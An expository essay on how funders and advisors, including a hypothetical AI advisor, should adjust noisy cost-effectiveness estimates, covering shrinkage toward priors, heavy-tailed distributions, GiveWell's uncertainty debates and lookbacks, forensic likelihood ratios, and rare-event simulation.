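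The best evidence on the shape of a real prior comes from technology companies, which run thousands of A/B tests, showing two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best way to run these tests depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare, unpredictable successes. A firm should run a few large experiments if the distribution of gains has thin tails, but test many ideas in small experiments if the tails are very heavy, since even a small test can detect an enormous effect.

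A 2018 draft of the paper by Azevedo and colleagues analyses 1,466 tests on Microsoft's Bing search engine. The main measure was how often users found what they were looking for. Most ideas changed this very little, and the standard deviation of the measured effects was 0.063 percent. But the largest gain was 1.5 percent, about 24 standard deviations from the average, which would essentially never happen under a normal distribution. The estimated tail was so heavy that the variance of the true effects would be infinite.

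*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) works out how a firm with a prior like Bing's should interpret its results. The firm should shrink small effects aggressively, even those that just pass the usual test of statistical significance, because most of them are due to chance. It should hardly shrink the outliers. If implementing an idea costs as much as a 0.01 percent gain is worth, the firm should require a result at least 2.39 standard errors above zero. If the cost is five times higher, the threshold rises only to 3.61 standard errors.

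Bing's errors are very unlike B's, so this does not justify taking B's estimate nearly at face value. Each Bing test averaged over millions of users, typically about 20 million, so its random error was close to normally distributed. The error in B's estimate comes from a chain of judgments. One mistaken judgment could make the estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the errors may well have a heavier tail than the true values do.

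Azevedo and colleagues note in the draft that if true effects at Bing were normally distributed but a few faulty experiments produced large outliers, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the true effects had a heavy tail. They therefore removed tests that showed any sign of a technical problem. They also warn against extrapolating from Bing to settings such as anti-poverty programmes.

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they use earlier studies to analyse a new trial. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi observe that prior information may be substantial about a distribution's centre and spread but is very weak about its tails, which are crucial when the prior and the data conflict. They favour heavy-tailed priors, which drop out of the calculation when they prove irrelevant, and suggest that light-tailed ones may be called "dogmatic". But clinical data are usually more trustworthy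 than a speculative estimate. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, explain that modellers choose heavy tails to resolve conflicts in favour of the source they find more credible. For option B, choosing the tails is therefore close to deciding whether to believe the estimate. The existing proofs are of limited help here, because O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, find that they do not begin to cover models as complex as those in routine use.

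An advisor can make the prior's tail heavier without complicated mathematics by mixing several normal distributions of different widths. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) explains the method for website tests. The calculation attributes small results mainly to a narrow distribution and shrinks them heavily. As results get larger, it gives more weight to a wide distribution and shrinks them much less.

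A mixture can also represent doubt about the prior for option B. If the funder gives equal weight to the priors with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the adjusted estimate is about 3,260 lives. B beats A as long as the funder gives the wider prior a weight of more than about 24 percent. The wider prior has a disproportionate influence because its adjusted estimate is about seven times as large as the narrower prior's, so a funder who merely suspects that such projects vary enormously will often choose B.

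### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky used the shrinkage formula in 2011, in the essay for GiveWell that introduced the restaurant and beer examples, to argue that a rough estimate of an enormous benefit should count for almost nothing. The argument has four premises:

1. An estimate of an action's value is a noisy measurement, so a funder should combine it with a prior.
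2. Experience provides a prior for how much one's actions achieve. Karnofsky takes it to be normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in suitable units.
3. The errors are normal too.
4. When an extravagant claim has little evidence behind it, the error is about as large as the claim. If the estimate is *X*, the true value could easily be zero or 2*X*, so the error has a standard deviation of *X*.

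The weight on the estimate is then 1/(1 + *X*²), and the adjusted value is

*X* / (*X*² + 1),

which is just under 1/*X* for large *X*. A claim of 10 units is worth about 0.1 after adjustment and a claim of 100 units about 0.01. The bigger the promise, the less it should move the funder. Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about a stranger who makes an outlandish threat to extract a little money. If the prior for projects like B had a mean and standard deviation of 200 lives, and B's error were 10,000 lives, B's adjusted estimate would be about 204.

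Karnofsky also concludes that the usual safety margins are too small. An analyst who gives a calculation a 99.99 percent chance of being worthless might feel very cautious, yet is only multiplying the claimed value by 0.0001. The result still grows with the claim, so a large enough claim would always outweigh the alternatives. The right discount has to depend on the quality of the estimate, the strength of the prior and how far the estimate is from the prior.

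The result depends heavily on the premise about errors. In Karnofsky's model, a worthless project could easily receive an estimate of any size, since the estimate would be only one standard deviation too high. In the logarithmic model of option B, the error has a standard deviation of one factor of ten, whatever the size of the estimate. A project worth 200 lives would need an error of 1.7 standard deviations to receive an estimate of 10,000 lives, and one of 3.7 to receive an estimate of a million. A larger estimate is therefore still evidence of a larger true value. A hundredfold increase in the raw estimate multiplies the adjusted one by about 2.5 under the prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 10 under the wider one. Karnofsky writes that the analysis extends to log-normal distributions. The weighting formula does extend to them, but a larger raw estimate leads to a smaller adjusted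 one only if the error, measured in factors of ten, grows with the raw estimate.

The right assumption for B depends on why its estimate is large. Most of the doubt about B concerns the 1 in 10,000 odds, not the 100 million deaths. Doubling the death toll would not make those odds less certain, so a fixed error seems reasonable. Karnofsky's assumption is better suited to payoffs that an advocate could inflate at will, because the size of such a claim carries almost no information.

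In the comments on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, objected to the shape of the prior. He agreed that funders should adjust estimates toward a prior, but argued that in extreme cases such as Pascal's mugging the correct distribution is neither normal nor log-normal. He added that even the cost-effectiveness of health programmes is not really log-normal, because some programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost. Karnofsky replied that a normal or log-normal distribution was a more reasonable approximation than Ord seemed to think, and that most of the argument did not depend on it.

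Each has a point. Suppose the prior had a tail like the one in the Bing data, where the chance of exceeding a large value *s* falls in proportion to 1/*s*^1.15, and the error still grew with the claim. Making a claim 100 times larger would then cut its adjusted value by about half, compared with 99 percent under the normal prior. The adjusted value would still decline as claims grew, as Karnofsky described, but much more slowly.

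A thin-tailed prior can also rule out real outliers. Under the log-scale prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that a project of B's type is truly worth a million lives is less than one in ten trillion. Under the prior with a standard deviation of 1, it is about one in 9,000. If such a project existed and the advisor estimated its value correctly, the narrower prior would shrink a million lives to about 1,870, and the funder would choose the health programme instead. One such mistake would lose more value than hundreds of ordinary ones. It is hard to see how experience with even a few thousand projects could justify odds of one in ten trillion.

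More evidence can overcome even a narrow prior if it is independent. Karnofsky puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If four analysts with independent errors of the same size each valued B at 10,000 lives, the adjusted estimate under the narrower prior would rise from 743 to about 1,970, and a fifth such analysis would make B the better choice. Five analyses that rely on the same guess about B's odds would raise the estimate little more than one would.

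Karnofsky does not recommend routinely calculating adjusted estimates. He argues that formal priors omit much of what people know, and that a stated intuition can be more accurate than a formula. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the essay, commented that its purpose was to show that literal estimates mislead, and that using it for a precise calculation would be much harder. Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that the true values of philanthropic projects plausibly differ by many orders of magnitude, and that unaided intuition is often insensitive to such differences. That insensitivity is a strong reason to keep some arithmetic when the stakes range from hundreds of lives to millions.

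### Can ignorance become a prior?

Chris Smith, formerly the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, makes a deeper objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019). The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse requires a known prior and a known error size. An organisation could work these out from long records of its estimates and its projects' results, but most philanthropists have no such records, and many of the causes they consider are new.

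Smith borrows the term *wrong-way reduction* from the writer David Chapman. It means trying to solve a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people don't have. Choosing between B and A is hard because nobody knows B's value. The shrinkage formula solves that problem for anyone who knows how the values of such projects and the errors in their estimates are distributed, but these distributions may be harder to know than B's value.

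The essay gives an example of what Smith calls a hazy probability. Asked how likely it is that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of an entire human brain) within Smith's lifetime, Smith might say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and finally compromise on 1 in 1,000. A calculation that treats this number like the odds of a coin toss gives it a precision it doesn't have. Assigning equal probabilities to all the possibilities doesn't help in general, because Smith says "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

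Smith also finds Karnofsky's position inconsistent, because anyone who can draw a prior can put it into the formula, whether or not they can justify it. If Karnofsky's intuition can't go into a formula, Smith suspects that it isn't a prior and that applying it is closer to ordinary critical thinking. Smith would rather look for projects that seem promising under several models, consult experts, learn more about the subject and favour work whose results are observable in the short term.

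An anonymous commenter defends the use of priors in the online discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, saying that people can always specify one. Smith answers that any particular prior is very hard to defend, and the commenter responds that it is equally hard to attack. The commenter adds that Bayesian theory already separates solid probabilities from hazy ones by their robustness, meaning how little they would change with new evidence. Smith accepts that robustness is relevant but doubts that anyone can measure it reliably in these cases.

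The most effective reply is that the curse also applies to Smith's alternative. A funder who picks the project that looks good under the largest number of models is still choosing a maximum, and will tend to pick projects that looked good under some of those models by luck. Without probabilities, it is unclear how to correct for this.

Smith gives GiveWell's estimates for mass deworming as a practical case. They relied heavily on one study with some odd features, from a place where infections were much heavier than in many areas the programmes now serve. GiveWell used many discounts and assumptions to apply the result to those areas. Smith doubted that anyone could do this reliably, even with care, and would have asked experts about treating light infections and then funded a different programme. But a funder who follows that advice also gives the original estimate a low weight because of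 its large error. Explicit shrinkage can lead to the same decision, and differs mainly in that the funder writes the weight down.

Smith's objection weakens the claim that an adjusted estimate is precise more than it weakens the case for shrinking. A funder who refuses to specify a prior still has to choose between A and B, and taking the 10,000 literally amounts to giving the estimate a weight of one. But if an advisor reports "743 lives" for B without saying that 5,323 was about as defensible, the funder can't tell that the figure depends on a guess. The advisor could more usefully say that B is better only if the prior standard deviation is above 0.74. The funder could then ask what evidence there is about how much such projects vary.

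### Finding a reference class for a one-off project

That evidence must come from a *reference class*, a set of projects similar enough to B to show how such projects usually turn out. Where thousands of similar cases exist, statisticians can estimate the prior from those cases, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. In the simplest version that Azevedo and colleagues describe, statisticians assume a general shape for the prior, find the parameters that best explain the past estimates given their known errors, and use the resulting prior to adjust each estimate.

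They also present a shortcut called Tweedie's formula, for normal errors of equal size. If *f*(*x*) is the density of the estimates around *x*, the adjusted estimate is

*x* + σ² × (the slope of ln *f* at *x*).

Above the average, larger estimates are usually rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. The formula requires no explicit prior. An AI advisor that had scored 10,000 ideas could estimate the slope from those scores.

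It would still need to know the size of its errors, and a moderate mistake about that size can change the result a lot. In titotal's speculative group, the estimates have a variance of about 50,000. Subtracting the true error variance of 40,000 leaves 10,000 for the real differences between projects, so the right weight is 0.2. An analyst who thought the errors had a standard deviation of 150 lives instead of 200 would subtract only 22,500 and use a weight of 0.55. The top speculative estimate of 725 lives would then shrink to about 400, although the true value of the top project averages 145.

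One way to measure the errors is to estimate each project twice. Azevedo and colleagues describe a version of sample splitting that predicts the result in one half of each A/B test from the result in the other half, which shows how much of an estimate carries over to fresh data. An advisor could similarly commission two separate analyses of each project. But if both came from the same AI model, their shared mistakes would not show up as disagreement, and the advisor would shrink its estimates too little.

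The choice of class is a separate problem. Azevedo and colleagues point out in their 2018 draft that a prior averaged over ideas engineers consider good and ideas they consider bad is wrong for both. They limited their data to parts of Bing where engineers could not easily predict which ideas would succeed. B might belong with health grants of $10 million, with pandemic research, or with all attempts to prevent rare disasters. These classes differ in typical value, but their difference in spread probably matters more for B. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the median would have to fall from 200 lives to below about 28 before A became the better choice. With the median still at 200, reducing the standard deviation to 0.7 would be enough.

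Brian Slesinsky, a commenter on the essay for GiveWell, proposed avoiding the problem by treating the choice as a contest in which each of *N* charities starts with a 1 in *N* chance of being the best. Karnofsky rejected this because an artificial prior leaves out what people already know. The method also wouldn't show how much better the best charity is, which the funder needs to know to compare B with A.

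A more promising approach is to break B into parts and find a reference class for each. Historical data and simulations can help estimate the chance of a pandemic. Past research programmes can show how often a project of this kind produces a working product, and past public health policies can show how often governments adopt one. These records would reduce the error in B's estimate, but the last part, the chance that an adopted product stops a pandemic that would have killed 100 million people, has no close precedent. There is reason for caution about that part, since Karnofsky reported that the more GiveWell's staff examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found.

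## Who should make the adjustment, the advisor or the reader

Whether the advisor or the funder shrinks option B's estimate, a misunderstanding about who has done it can change the decision.

*Double adjustment* is the error in which advisor and reader both discount the same number for the same reason. Suppose the advisor uses the narrower prior, with a median of 200 lives and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and reports that B is worth 743 lives. The funder has the same prior, mistakes 743 for a raw figure and shrinks it again. On the log scale 743 is 2.87, so the median becomes 2.30 + 0.2 × (2.87 − 2.30) = 2.41, or about 260 lives. The mean is 1.7 times the median, or about 442 lives.

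This prior gave B a mean of 388 lives before anyone analysed it. The analysis should have raised that figure to 743, so a funder who ends up at 442 has kept only about 15 percent of the increase. If a grants committee then shrank the estimate a third time, the result would be 398. Repeating the formula can never lower the estimate below 388, but someone who habitually divides every speculative estimate by ten would turn 743 into 74.

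The estimate for Option A hardly changes under any of these adjustments, because it contains almost no error and so keeps nearly all its weight. Double adjustment therefore particularly disadvantages speculative projects.

The opposite error occurs when each side assumes the other has made the adjustment. The advisor reports 10,000 lives and expects the funder to discount the estimate, while the funder assumes a competent advisor has already done so. The funder then values B at more than 13 times the figure both would have accepted, and turns down the health programme.

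The table shows what three kinds of reader would conclude from each report. A is the better choice with a prior standard deviation of 0.5, but B is narrowly better with 0.75.

| Reader | Raw report, prior 0.5 | Adjusted report, prior 0.5 | Raw report, prior 0.75 | Adjusted report, prior 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every number at face value | 10,000: chooses B, wrongly | 743: chooses A | 10,000: chooses B | 2,124: chooses B |
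| Always discounts | 743: chooses A | 442: chooses A | 2,124: chooses B | 1,216: chooses A, wrongly |
| Knows how the advisor made the number | 743: chooses A | 743: chooses A | 2,124: chooses B | 2,124: chooses B |

The first wrong choice loses 1,257 expected lives and the second only 124. But adjusting twice can be just as harmful. With a prior standard deviation of 0.85, B is worth about 3,140 lives, but a funder who discounts it twice still chooses A.

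Only the third reader can safely use either report. An advisor could guess a funder's habits and change its number to offset them, but that would mislead any funder who knew the method. Labeling the number as raw or adjusted is simpler. In principle, a reader who knows the prior and the error size can recover the raw figure from the adjusted one. Dividing 743 by 1.7 gives a median of 437, which is 2.19 times the prior median of 200. Since the estimate had a weight of one fifth, the raw figure is 200 times the fifth power of 2.19, or about 10,000. But this calculation is sensitive to rounding. If the advisor had rounded 743 to 700, the same steps would give about 7,400, so the advisor should print both figures.

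Discounting an estimate twice is legitimate if each discount corrects a different problem. Suppose estimates like B's are noisy and also typically twice the true value. The advisor should first halve 10,000 to 5,000 and then shrink it, which gives about 647 lives under the narrower prior. A reader therefore needs to know the reason for each discount and its size.

### GiveWell and the 20th percentile

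Noah Haber's *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022) criticises GiveWell for funding programmes whose best-guess cost-effectiveness passes a threshold, however uncertain that guess is. This favours programmes with noisy estimates because of the optimizer's curse. GiveWell had already discounted its figures, and it had to answer Haber's call for a further discount. It awarded the essay one of two $20,000 first prizes in a contest for critiques of its work.

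Haber proposed that GiveWell assign probability distributions to its key inputs and run each model many times with random draws from them, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. GiveWell would then judge each programme by a low point in the results, such as the 20th percentile, which four out of five simulated results exceed. If the distribution of estimates for B has a median of 10,000 lives and a standard deviation of a factor of ten, its 20th percentile is about 1,440 lives, and B ranks below A.

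GiveWell declined in December 2023, in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It agreed that taking noisy data at face value would be a serious mistake, but said that it mostly avoids this by discounting the inputs. Its largest example is deworming, which a long-running study found raised treated children's income as adults by 10 percent a year. GiveWell counts only 13 percent of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result elsewhere and it seems too large given the modest effects on schooling. It takes the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine almost at face value, because several well-run trials found consistent results.

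If the inputs already reflect what GiveWell believes, ranking programmes by the 20th percentile penalizes uncertain ones a second time. For example, under the prior with a standard deviation of 1, option B beats A with an adjusted estimate of 5,323 lives, but the 20th percentile of the same adjusted distribution is only about 360 lives.

GiveWell acknowledged that it could instead stop discounting its inputs and shrink the final result toward a prior for each programme. It preferred this to using a fixed percentile, which need not match anyone's beliefs, but still thought it a bad idea in practice. Staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a cost-effectiveness figure is. Discounting only the final figure would also leave them without a best guess for each input, and mistakes in the inputs would be harder to notice.

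This is a good argument for adjusting inputs, but doing so makes the final number harder for outsiders to interpret. GiveWell found that it had not discounted some inputs at all. Its estimates of how much insecticide resistance weakens bed nets came from averages of very noisy tests, and they implied that resistance reduced the nets' effect by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria. A final estimate that uses such inputs is partly raw and partly adjusted, so even a reader who knows GiveWell's general policy can't tell how much to discount it.

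For an extreme-tail intervention like B, the percentile rule also ignores the part of the distribution that could justify funding it. A commenter on the essay objected that if the true values of programmes have a heavy tail, the best ones are so far ahead that errors would seldom change the order. Haber replied that the proposed rules are very sensitive to the lower tail but not to how heavy the upper tail is. In the earlier example with three possible odds for B, the 20th percentile is ten lives because the advisor gives almost half the weight to odds of 1 in 10 million. Raising the weight on odds of 1 in 100 from 0.5 to 1 percent, and lowering the weight on the worst odds to match, would add 5,000 expected lives but leave the 20th percentile at ten.

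*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, another entry in the contest, applies explicit shrinkage to GiveWell's estimates for its top charities, using a normal prior. New Incentives, which gives small cash payments to caregivers in northern Nigeria who have their children vaccinated, fell from second place to fourth. GiveWell had already partly discounted the estimates, so the calculation risked adjusting them twice. The author no longer supports some of the essay's arguments.

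GiveWell admitted that it can't tell whether its own method or Haber's is more accurate, because it usually doesn't observe the true values needed to check them. It may be discounting the deworming result too much or too little. It hoped to learn more from *lookbacks*, reviews that compare a past grant's predicted results with what GiveWell later believes happened.

### What the lookbacks can test

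GiveWell's first two lookbacks revised its estimates in opposite directions. *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) reports that staff had predicted a $17 million grant to New Incentives would avert about 4,300 deaths, and they now think it averted about 7,900. For the first two years of a Helen Keller Intl vitamin A programme in Nigeria, they had predicted 2,200 deaths averted and now estimate 450. That prediction was almost five times the current estimate, and an error of about that size would bring option B down to the level of A.

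GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a June webinar, covered three more grants. A bed net distribution in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and a pneumonia programme in Tanzania were about as cost-effective as expected. The other grant was for chlorine dispensers, which the charity Evidence Action installs at rural water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. Only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated.

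New Incentives did better than predicted mainly because the cost per enrolled child fell from about $40 to about $20. GiveWell attributes this to economies of scale, the charity's own savings and a fall in the value of Nigeria's currency. This doesn't show whether GiveWell discounted the medical evidence correctly. An early version of the New Incentives review, GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), mentions a 14 percent reduction in the assumed effectiveness of vaccines and calls it very speculative. GiveWell used much the same evidence on vaccines for its prediction and its later estimate, so comparing the two would barely reveal an error in that evidence.

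The dispensers are a more direct test. In its 2022 model, GiveWell reduced the number of users by 10 percent in case Evidence Action's monitoring was too optimistic. GiveWell was right to make a reduction, but it should have been about 70 percent if the true number was a third of the resulting estimate. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, recorded in February 2026, attributes the overestimate to five or six separate problems. One was that Evidence Action's own staff measured chlorine by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, which left room for favourable readings.

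GiveWell avoided a double adjustment in the same grant. Its September 2025 *Lookback* on the dispensers used an early survey to lower the number of users from 5.1 million to 3.7 million. Staff then removed an old 10 percent discount because the new figure already corrected for the same problem. Keeping the discount would have reduced the number to about 3.3 million. Staff could remove it because someone had recorded the discount and the reason for it, which would have been much harder if the estimate had just been lowered out of general caution.

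For bed nets, GiveWell went further and measured the effect on deaths. It compared children born just before a net campaign reached their province with children born just after, and found a fall in child mortality close to the 25 percent it had expected. This comparison tests the estimated effect, including any discounts applied to it. A similar check on deworming would have to follow treated and untreated children into adulthood and compare their incomes.

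Five grants are too few to show whether GiveWell's discounts are right on average, and the reviews can also contain errors. Twelve days after publishing the first two, GiveWell found a mistake that had led it to understate the deaths New Incentives averted by roughly half. Still, the results are evidence against adding a standard extra discount to every figure, which would have made the vitamin A and dispenser estimates more accurate but the New Incentives estimate less accurate. For a project like B, a lookback could check the costs and whether the project delivered what it promised, but there would almost certainly be no averted catastrophe to count.

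### The British rule for analysts

The UK government assigns the adjustment to the analyst. *The Green Book (2026)* is its current guidance on appraising policies and projects. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias starts from the view that appraisers tend to be too optimistic. It tells them to adjust their estimates of costs, benefits and duration explicitly, using data from similar past projects and allowing for the features of the current one.

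Appraisers who lack good data of their own can use standard percentages for broad types of project. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* bases these percentages on a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, which measured how far past projects had run over budget and over time.

A rule like this can prevent both errors in the table. Officials who read an appraisal know that the analyst was supposed to make the adjustment, and if it is explicit, they can see its size. The rule also gives the task to the person who has the data, since a minister is unlikely to know how often hospitals or railways exceed their budgets.

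It would help much less with option B. The guidance calls for adjusting benefits too, but its standard percentages cover only costs and duration, for which governments have long records. Doubling B's cost would halve the lives it saves per dollar, whereas the narrower prior reduces B's value by a factor of 13. An analyst couldn't take that second correction from a table of past projects and would have to rely on judgment, so the funder might reasonably want a say in it.

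### Leaving the prior to the reader

Forensic scientists have a method for keeping the expert's evidence separate from the reader's prior. Many of them, especially in Europe, summarize their findings as a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

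If a fibre match is 1,000 times more likely when the suspect was at the scene than when they weren't, a juror who started with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the suspect was there should move to 1 to 10, and a juror who started at 1 to 10 should move to 100 to 1. The expert can report the factor of 1,000 without knowing either juror's starting odds.

An advisor could report on B in the same way. If the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an estimate of 10,000 lives is about 4.2 times as likely for a project truly worth 10,000 lives as for one truly worth 200. A funder who thinks 200-life projects are 50 times as common would then put the odds that B is a 10,000-life project rather than a 200-life one at about 1 to 12. Reporting the ratio makes double adjustment unlikely, because the advisor has applied no prior. It also shows the funder that the analysis is weak evidence,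 which the estimate alone does not.

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dispute the theory behind this division of labour. They argue that Bayes' rule describes how people should update their own beliefs using their own likelihood ratio, and that nothing in the theory justifies substituting an expert's.

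One reason is that a likelihood ratio usually depends on priors of its own. "B saves more lives than A" covers many possibilities, from 2,001 lives to millions, and the probability of the evidence under that claim depends on how much weight each possibility gets. For B, the weighting makes little difference. The estimate favours the claim over its opposite by a factor of about 3.2 when the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 3.8 when it has a standard deviation of 1.

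Their other reason, which matters much more here, is that the ratio depends on the expert's modelling choices, and data rarely settle which model is right. Lund and Iyer illustrate this with glass fragments from a broken window, where even 2,269 reference samples are compatible with many models. They want experts to show the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions could produce. For B, the key assumption is the size of the error. If its standard deviation were half an order of magnitude, the ratio of 4.2 would become about 320. If it were two orders of magnitude, the ratio would be 1.4, and the analysis would provide almost no evidence. So even a funder who supplies the prior depends on the advisor's judgment of its own accuracy.

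Eleven specialists agree in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018) that jurors should not simply adopt an expert's ratio, but they call the criticism a "straw man" because nobody recommends this. They say that the expert explains how she reached her ratio, lawyers cross-examine her, and the jurors accept, reject or change the ratio. They also deny that there is a true ratio, since a ratio describes someone's state of knowledge. They consider it good practice to test how sensitive a ratio is to its assumptions, and say that courts already examine those assumptions.

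Both sides want the expert to disclose the assumptions, so they differ less in practice than in tone. But the reply relies on cross-examination, and a funder reading a memo has no opposing lawyer. An AI advisor can easily answer follow-up questions, but the funder has to know which ones to ask. An advisor that reports a ratio for B should therefore say, without being asked, how the ratio changes with the assumed error.

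An advisor also has less reason to withhold the prior from a funder than a scientist has to withhold it from a jury. Jurors must weigh the scientist's evidence together with testimony that the scientist has not heard. A funder may know less than the advisor about how projects like B usually turn out, and would have to make up a prior if the advisor offered none.

### Asking the reader for a prior

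The advisor can also ask the funder for a prior and do the arithmetic itself. *Informing specific decisions with rigorous evidence* (Fischer and Stein, 2021) describes this approach for researchers who evaluate a programme for a particular official. In the paper's example, a minister will expand a school feeding programme only if there is more than a 70 percent chance that it increases children's height by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Before the study, she puts the chance of an effect that large at 16 percent, and the chance of a harmful effect at the same figure.

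The researchers combine these beliefs with the results of a simulated trial. They find a 97 percent chance that the programme helps but only a 33 percent chance that it helps enough, so they advise against expanding it. They use the minister's prior and apply it only once. Fischer and Stein add that researchers should check the beliefs they collect rather than trust every decision-maker's word. An advisor would also do well to ask for a funder's prior before revealing its estimate, since a funder who has already seen "10,000 lives" may choose a prior to fit it.

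Few funders could say what standard deviation they expect on a log scale. It is easier for them to say what share of projects of B's type would save more than 2,000 lives in expectation if the typical one saves 200, so the advisor can ask that instead. The narrower prior implies about 2 percent and the wider one about 16 percent. Given an estimate of 10,000 lives with an error of one factor of ten, B is the better choice if the funder's answer is above about 9 percent.

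## Full distributions when the value lies in rare outcomes

Combining the estimate for option B with a prior produces a distribution of possible values, and the adjusted estimate is the mean of that distribution. Under the wider prior, which has a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the mean is 5,323 lives. If an advisor also reports the rest of the distribution, the funder can do several things that the mean alone doesn't allow. But the usual summaries of a distribution leave out nearly everything that matters about B.

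### What a distribution adds

A funder with a distribution can work out how much to spend on research before choosing. Under the wider prior, there is a 58 percent chance that B's true expected value is below A's 2,000 lives. Suppose a study could reveal that true value. By choosing A whenever B turned out to be worth less, the funder would save an average of 6,074 lives instead of 5,323. The difference of 751 lives is the *expected value of perfect information*:

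E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

If the funder paid for the study out of the same $10 million, and smaller grants did proportionally less good, it should spend at most about 12 percent of the budget (751/6,074) on the study. Under the narrower prior, the study would be worth about 104 lives, because B would have only a 7 percent chance of being better than A.

Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao did this calculation for five charities recommended by GiveWell, after replacing the single numbers in its models with distributions. They found that perfect information would be worth about 11 percent of the budget, and advised spending around a tenth of that on research, since no real study removes all uncertainty. Nearly all of the value came from studying New Incentives, which had a real chance of overtaking the leading charity because its estimated cost-effectiveness ranged from about a quarter of its average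 to more than twice it.

Distributions also help an analyst find the weakest inputs. For a charity that treats and prevents obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury, Nolan and colleagues varied one input at a time. The inputs most worth researching were the number of midwives the charity trains each year and the share of their careers they spend working elsewhere. In B's case, if the 5.8 percent chance of a pandemic is typically wrong by a factor of two and the whole estimate by a factor of ten, the pandemic model would account for only about 9 percent of the variance on the log scale. Most of the rest would come from the 1 in 580 guess about whether the project could stop a pandemic, so research should start there.

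*Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact*, an essay addressed to GiveWell, adds that donors could choose according to their own attitudes to risk. Its main argument is that distributions can change the conclusion. Its example comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which examines why we see no sign of other civilizations. In the paper's toy model, the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives one chance in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that implies 100 stars with intelligent life on average, and almost no chance of a galaxy with none. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21 percent of the time.

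The expected number of stars with life is 100 in both calculations, so the example has a narrower lesson for funders than the essay suggests. Using a full distribution can greatly change the estimated chance of achieving nothing while leaving the expected value the same. The mean changes only when the model is more complicated than a product of independent factors. In Nolan and colleagues' work on GiveWell's charities, the mean rose by 2 to 14 percent.

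### Medians, intervals and simulations

B's outcome distribution has a median of zero and a 99 percent interval that runs from zero to zero, the same as a project with no chance of success. Charts can also fail to show the difference. A chart of 50 equally likely dots, a format that researchers have tested on members of the public, cannot show odds below 2 percent. Showing B's chance of success would take 10,000 dots, with 9,999 of them at zero.

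Computer simulation is the standard way to produce a distribution from a complicated model, and it often fails here too. If an advisor simulates B 10,000 times, there is a 37 percent chance that no run succeeds, in which case the simulated mean is zero. The usual measure of its error would also be zero, because every run had the same result. The chance of exactly one success, which gives the correct mean of 10,000 lives, is also 37 percent. Otherwise the simulated mean is 20,000 or more.

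Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, explain how to measure the problem. For an event with probability *p*, the standard deviation of a single run, divided by the mean, is

√((1 − *p*)/*p*).

For B, the standard deviation is about 100 times the mean. Averaging over *N* runs divides this ratio by √*N*, so with 10,000 runs the standard error is as large as the mean. Reducing it to 10 percent of the mean takes about a million runs.

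The standard remedy is *importance sampling*. The analyst simulates an altered model in which success is common, then gives each success less weight to compensate. If the altered model gives B a 1 in 2 chance of success, each success counts for 1/5,000 of its value, and 100 runs are enough to reduce the error to 10 percent. In a complicated model, it is hard to know which routes to success to make more common. Bai and colleagues show that concentrating on the most likely route is often enough, but warn that it can cause underestimates. For a project as simple as B, it is easier to calculate the odds separately and simulate only the size of the benefit.

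The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a tool that compares health, animal welfare and existential risk projects by running 150,000 simulations of each. When the model included the distant future, the expected value of projects to prevent human extinction switched between positive and negative from one set of simulations to the next, and became stable only after billions of simulations. If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making any difference, it will make a difference in only one or two of 150,000 simulations on average. If such projects sometimes backfire, the sign of the estimate may depend on a single simulation.

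The estimate distribution is less extreme, but its usual summaries are still misleading. Under the wider prior, the middle half of the distribution for B's expected value runs from about 470 to 4,240 lives. The mean of 5,323 is above this range, and the true value has a 79 percent chance of being below the mean. The top 5 percent of the distribution accounts for about 49 percent of the mean. In a 50-dot chart of this distribution, the highest dot would represent about a third of B's value.

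The gap between the median and the mean can be much wider. Sandberg and colleagues also recombined published guesses about each factor in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. The resulting distribution had a median of 100 civilizations and a mean of 53 million.

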